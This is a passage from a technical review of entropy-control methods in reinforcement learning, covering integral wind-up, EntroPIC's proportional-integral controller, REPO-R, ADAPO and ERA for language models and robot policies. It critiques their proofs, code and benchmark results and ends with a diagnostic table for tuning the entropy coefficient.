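Wind-up happens when the running sum keeps growing while entropy has not yet responded. In the earlier example, if entropy stayed 0.1 nats below the target for 50 steps, α would reach 0.25, or 25 times the value needed to hold entropy steady. Once the policy began to respond, a single step would raise entropy by almost half a nat.

A collapsed policy is especially prone to this. When the policy is nearly deterministic, an entropy bonus barely changes it at first, so the coefficient keeps rising and entropy can eventually explode.

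A cap on the coefficient, such as the one in AEnt, limits the damage. The software should also stop adding to the running sum while the coefficient is at its cap. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) instead replaces the sum with a weighted average, in which old errors fade. The average can't grow beyond the largest recent error, but it loses the main advantage of an integral term, because some gap remains under constant pressure from the reward. In the example, entropy would settle about 0.03 nats below the target.

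### EntroPIC's controller

*EntroPIC*, published by researchers at Tencent in November 2025, uses proportional and integral control without an entropy bonus. It changes how strongly the policy learns from tokens in better-than-average and worse-than-average responses. Writing u for the control signal, which the paper calls α, the rule is

u = K_P (H − H_target) + K_I × (sum of all earlier gaps H − H_target)

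Tokens that had a probability above 95 percent get a weight of 1 + u if their advantage is positive and 1 − u if it is negative. All other tokens keep a weight of 1. When entropy is too low, u is negative, so the policy learns less from its confident choices in correct responses and more from those in wrong ones.

The default gains are K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. If the target is 0.1 nats and entropy is 0.05, the proportional term sets u to −0.05, which gives weights of 0.95 and 1.05. If the gap lasted 100 steps, the integral term would add another −0.05. These corrections are gentle compared with Skywork's.

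The probability threshold matters because a positive advantage lowers entropy when the token is already likely but raises it when the token is unlikely, since making an unlikely token more likely flattens the distribution. In the paper's ablations, high-probability tokens had the larger effect on entropy, and training was steadier with a threshold of 95 percent than with 50 percent or no threshold.

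The appendix describes u as rising when entropy falls, which is the opposite of the formula. The printed code agrees with the formula.

### The convergence argument

The proof treats the logits as free parameters and assumes that all positive advantages are equal, as are all negative ones. To first order, the gap e then changes by

e ← e − C(K_P e + K_I S) + D

where S is the running sum, C is how strongly entropy responds to u, and D is the drift that remains when u is zero. This is the same model as in the table above. With a constant D and no integral term, the gap settles at D/(C K_P). With an integral term, S grows until it cancels D, and the gap goes to zero. The loop is stable if C(2K_P + K_I) is below 4. At the default gains, C has to be below about 2, which small learning rates should easily satisfy.

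For on-policy training, the paper claims that proportional control is enough. Its proof sets D to zero, on the grounds that entropy must be steady once it has reached the target. But in the paper's experiments with plain on-policy GRPO, where u is always zero, entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps, which contradicts this. Keeping the integral term is safer in both settings.

C also varies. It shrinks as the policy becomes certain and is zero when every response to a prompt earns the same reward, so the controller is weakest when entropy has already collapsed.

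The extension to confident tokens has a more basic error. Its formula for C sums over pairs of different tokens at the same position whose probabilities both exceed the 95 percent threshold. No such pair can exist, so C is zero, which would mean the controller has no effect. In the experiments, the controller does have an effect, so the error is in the proof, not the method.

The printed code limits u to between −1 and 1 but places no limit on the running sum. With a target of 0.1 nats, if entropy jumped to 5 nats for 20 steps, the sum alone would contribute 0.98 to u. Entropy can't be negative, so it can never be more than 0.1 nats below the target, and removing that contribution would take at least 980 steps. The code also adds to the sum each time it computes the loss, so splitting a batch into more pieces raises the integral gain. Anyone adopting the method should limit the sum and update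 it once per batch.

### EntroPIC's results

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics after light supervised fine-tuning, with a sampling temperature of 0.6 and an entropy target of 0.1 nats. Each 2,000-step run covered about a million prompts and took around 20,000 GPU-hours. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with 4 or 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | Method | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
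|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fine-tuned model | 45.5 | 68.3 |
| One gradient step per batch | GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| One gradient step per batch | Skywork's rule | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| One gradient step per batch | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Four gradient steps per batch | GRPO | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| Four gradient steps per batch | EntroPIC, proportional only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Four gradient steps per batch | EntroPIC | 54.7 | 73.2 |

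EntroPIC held entropy at the target in both settings. With four gradient steps, proportional control alone did not, as the theory predicts. But the full controller with four steps scored slightly below GRPO with one step and no entropy control.

EntroPIC leads Skywork's rule by 1.8 points on both measures, but this lead is uncertain because EntroPIC's own scores vary between comparisons. In a separate comparison of targets, EntroPIC with the same target of 0.1 scored 57.4 and 72.5, which differ from its scores in the main comparison by 1.3 and 4.5 points. The main comparison used each method's best checkpoint, which may explain some of the difference.

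Raising the entropy target from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3 nats lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 56.3 and then 56.0, but raised the share of problems solved at least once from 72.5 to 74.9 and then 75.5. A user who wants one good answer would therefore choose a lower target than a user who can check many answers.

The target also had to change with the training setup. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the researchers used 0.3 nats, close to the model's starting entropy, and accuracy was about four points above GRPO's. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with responses of up to 32,768 tokens, they used 0.4 nats. That model averaged 65.4 over nine benchmarks. Two other models trained from the same starting point averaged 63.7 and 62.1, but they used different training recipes, so entropy control may not explain the gap.

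*EntroPIC* acknowledges that users must still choose the target entropy by hand and that the method may add little where on-policy training already keeps entropy stable.

### Controllers that double, halve or clip

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* tests two other controllers, both of which target the model's entropy at the first step. REPO-R adjusts each token's advantage according to its log-probability, so that rare successes count for more. It doubles the strength of this adjustment when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above. After enough halvings, the sign flips and the method pushes entropy down. The strength stays between 0.0001 and 0.05, so it can fall from the upper limit to the lower in nine steps, which limits wind-up.

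ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit in steps of 5 percent, keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32 above a ratio of 1. Both controllers kept entropy steady and scored higher than the versions of GRPO and DAPO they modify. But the paper's best result on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require operating apps, came from on-policy RLOO in float16 without entropy control.

### Building the bound into a robot's policy

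*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (ERA; Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes low entropy impossible by building the constraint into the last layer of the network. The critic and policy losses then contain no entropy term, and there is no α to adjust.

For a robot with D motor commands, the policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation σᵢ for each command. ERA starts every σᵢ at its maximum, σ_max, and computes how much total entropy the policy can give up before it reaches the target H₀:

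B = D ln(σ_max √(2πe)) − H₀

The network divides B among the commands with a softmax, and each command's share comes off its log standard deviation:

ln σᵢ = max( ln σ_max − B · shareᵢ, ln σ_min )

The shares add up to 1, so the total entropy is exactly H₀, or higher if some σᵢ reaches its minimum. The network can vary the precision of each command but can't reduce the total entropy below H₀. For two commands with σ_max = 1 and a target of 0 nats, B is 2.84. An even split gives both commands a standard deviation of 0.24, while an 80–20 split gives 0.10 and 0.57.

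This bound holds in every state, whereas soft actor-critic bounds only the average over states. Kang and colleagues also tried constraining the average over a batch and found little difference on walking and running tasks.

Confining actions to a motor's range removes some entropy, so the target needs an extra allowance, δ, to compensate. Kang and colleagues prove the guarantee for a sufficiently large δ but set δ to zero in their main experiments, where the proof covers only the distribution before the limits apply. They also tried learning δ with soft actor-critic's dual update. When they limited actions with a tanh function, a common method, δ grew explosively as actions approached the limits, and training collapsed. With a truncated normal distribution, training was stable whether δ was set to zero or learned.

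ERA improved soft actor-critic by more than 25 percent on difficult simulated humanoids and dogs, and by more than 30 percent on HumanoidBench, a harder set of humanoid tasks. It outperformed standard soft actor-critic at every entropy target tested on four of these tasks, with five runs each. The gains were slight on the older, simpler robots that most soft actor-critic papers use. The extra computation added about 6 percent to training time.

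### The version for language models

Kang and colleagues derived a similar layer for softmax outputs and used it for image classification. They rejected it for language models because it would force randomness at every position, including the many where only one token makes sense.

Their language-model version leaves sampling alone and changes only the update:

1. Average the entropy of the 20 percent of tokens in a response with the highest entropy.
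2. If the response has a positive advantage and this average is below a lower threshold, multiply the logits by k = 2 when computing the update, and divide the advantage by k.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, divide the logits by k and multiply the advantage by k.

Sharpening the distribution in step 2 raises entropy because the update is calculated as if the policy were more certain than it is, which reinforces common tokens less and rare ones more. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Doubling the logits changes these to 94 and 6. A correct response that contains the common token would normally raise that token's logit by 0.20, before the learning rate is applied, but now raises it by only 0.06. One that contains the rarer token raises that token's logit by 0.94 instead of 0.80.

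ERA's added push on a rare token is roughly proportional to the token's probability. Relative to that probability, an ordinary entropy bonus pushes a one-in-ten-million junk token about 16 times harder, so ERA should shift less probability to rare tokens. As a further precaution, the first stage of training computed probabilities from only the 20 largest logits.

The guarantee is much weaker than the one for robots. Kang and colleagues prove that entropy has some positive lower bound, but they don't show that this bound equals the chosen threshold. The proof makes five assumptions. One is that entropy already has a positive lower bound at some point in training. Another is that correct responses always supply a minimum amount of positive advantage, which fails when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. The derivation also relies on dividing the advantage, but the released code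 omits this step because it made no difference to the scores.

The thresholds did control entropy. Training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used thresholds of 0.45 and 3.0 nats for 600 steps, then a lower threshold of 0.2 and no upper one for another 500. Entropy levelled off in the first stage, fell quickly when the lower threshold dropped, and levelled off again. Because the other 80 percent of tokens have almost no entropy, a threshold of 0.45 corresponds to an average of only about 0.09 nats over all tokens. In an ablation without the upper threshold, entropy soon exploded.

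| Method | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO on high-entropy tokens only | 46.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 44.1 |
| KL-Cov, a related method with a KL penalty | 46.6 |
| ERA | 50.2 |

ERA raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 12.3 to 16.9 percent, which is the paper's headline gain of 37.4 percent. The difference is between one and two of the 30 problems, and training only on high-entropy tokens scored higher, at 17.7 percent. ERA's average gain of 4.5 points is better evidence, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.2 points. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov took eight gradient steps per batch and ERA took one, so ERA's lead over those two partly reflects on-policy training.

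ERA increased the time for computing log-probabilities by about 5.6 percent, and the time for a whole training step by a smaller percentage. It still uses feedback, since it adjusts to the measured entropy, but it keeps no running sum that could grow too large. ERA requires the user to choose two entropy levels, while EntroPIC requires one.

### Reading the curves together

A rising α can mean that the reward is driving entropy down, that the loop is partway through an oscillation, or that the software is measuring the wrong entropy. Telling these cases apart requires recording α, the entropy over the full vocabulary and over a nucleus, the reward, and the response length at every step.

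If the entropy target is too low for the policy to reach, α falls exponentially, as Xu and colleagues saw on MsPacman. If the target is too low but reachable, the loop works as designed and the training curves look steady, but Kobayashi warns that automatic tuning then leaves the policy with too little randomness to perform well.

The table assumes a rule that adds an entropy bonus with weight α. The table combines these observations with the arithmetic of the feedback loop, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

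| Problem | α | Full entropy | Nucleus entropy | Reward | Response length | Change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target too low to reach | Falls exponentially | Flat, above target | Flat, above zero | May keep rising | No clear sign | Raise the target above the plateau |
| Target reachable but too low | Small and steady | Settles at target | Near zero | Levels off early | No clear sign | Raise the target |
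| Leaking tail | Falls if the rule uses full entropy, rises if it uses the nucleus | Rises | Flat or falling at first | Falls | Often grows, with repetition | Restrict the bonus to likely tokens |
| Oscillation | Peaks a quarter-cycle after entropy's low point | Swings around target | Swings in step | Dips at the extremes | May swing too | Add a proportional term |
| Reward-driven collapse | Rises, perhaps to its cap | Falls below target | Falls | Rises quickly, then stalls | No clear sign | Take fewer gradient steps per batch |
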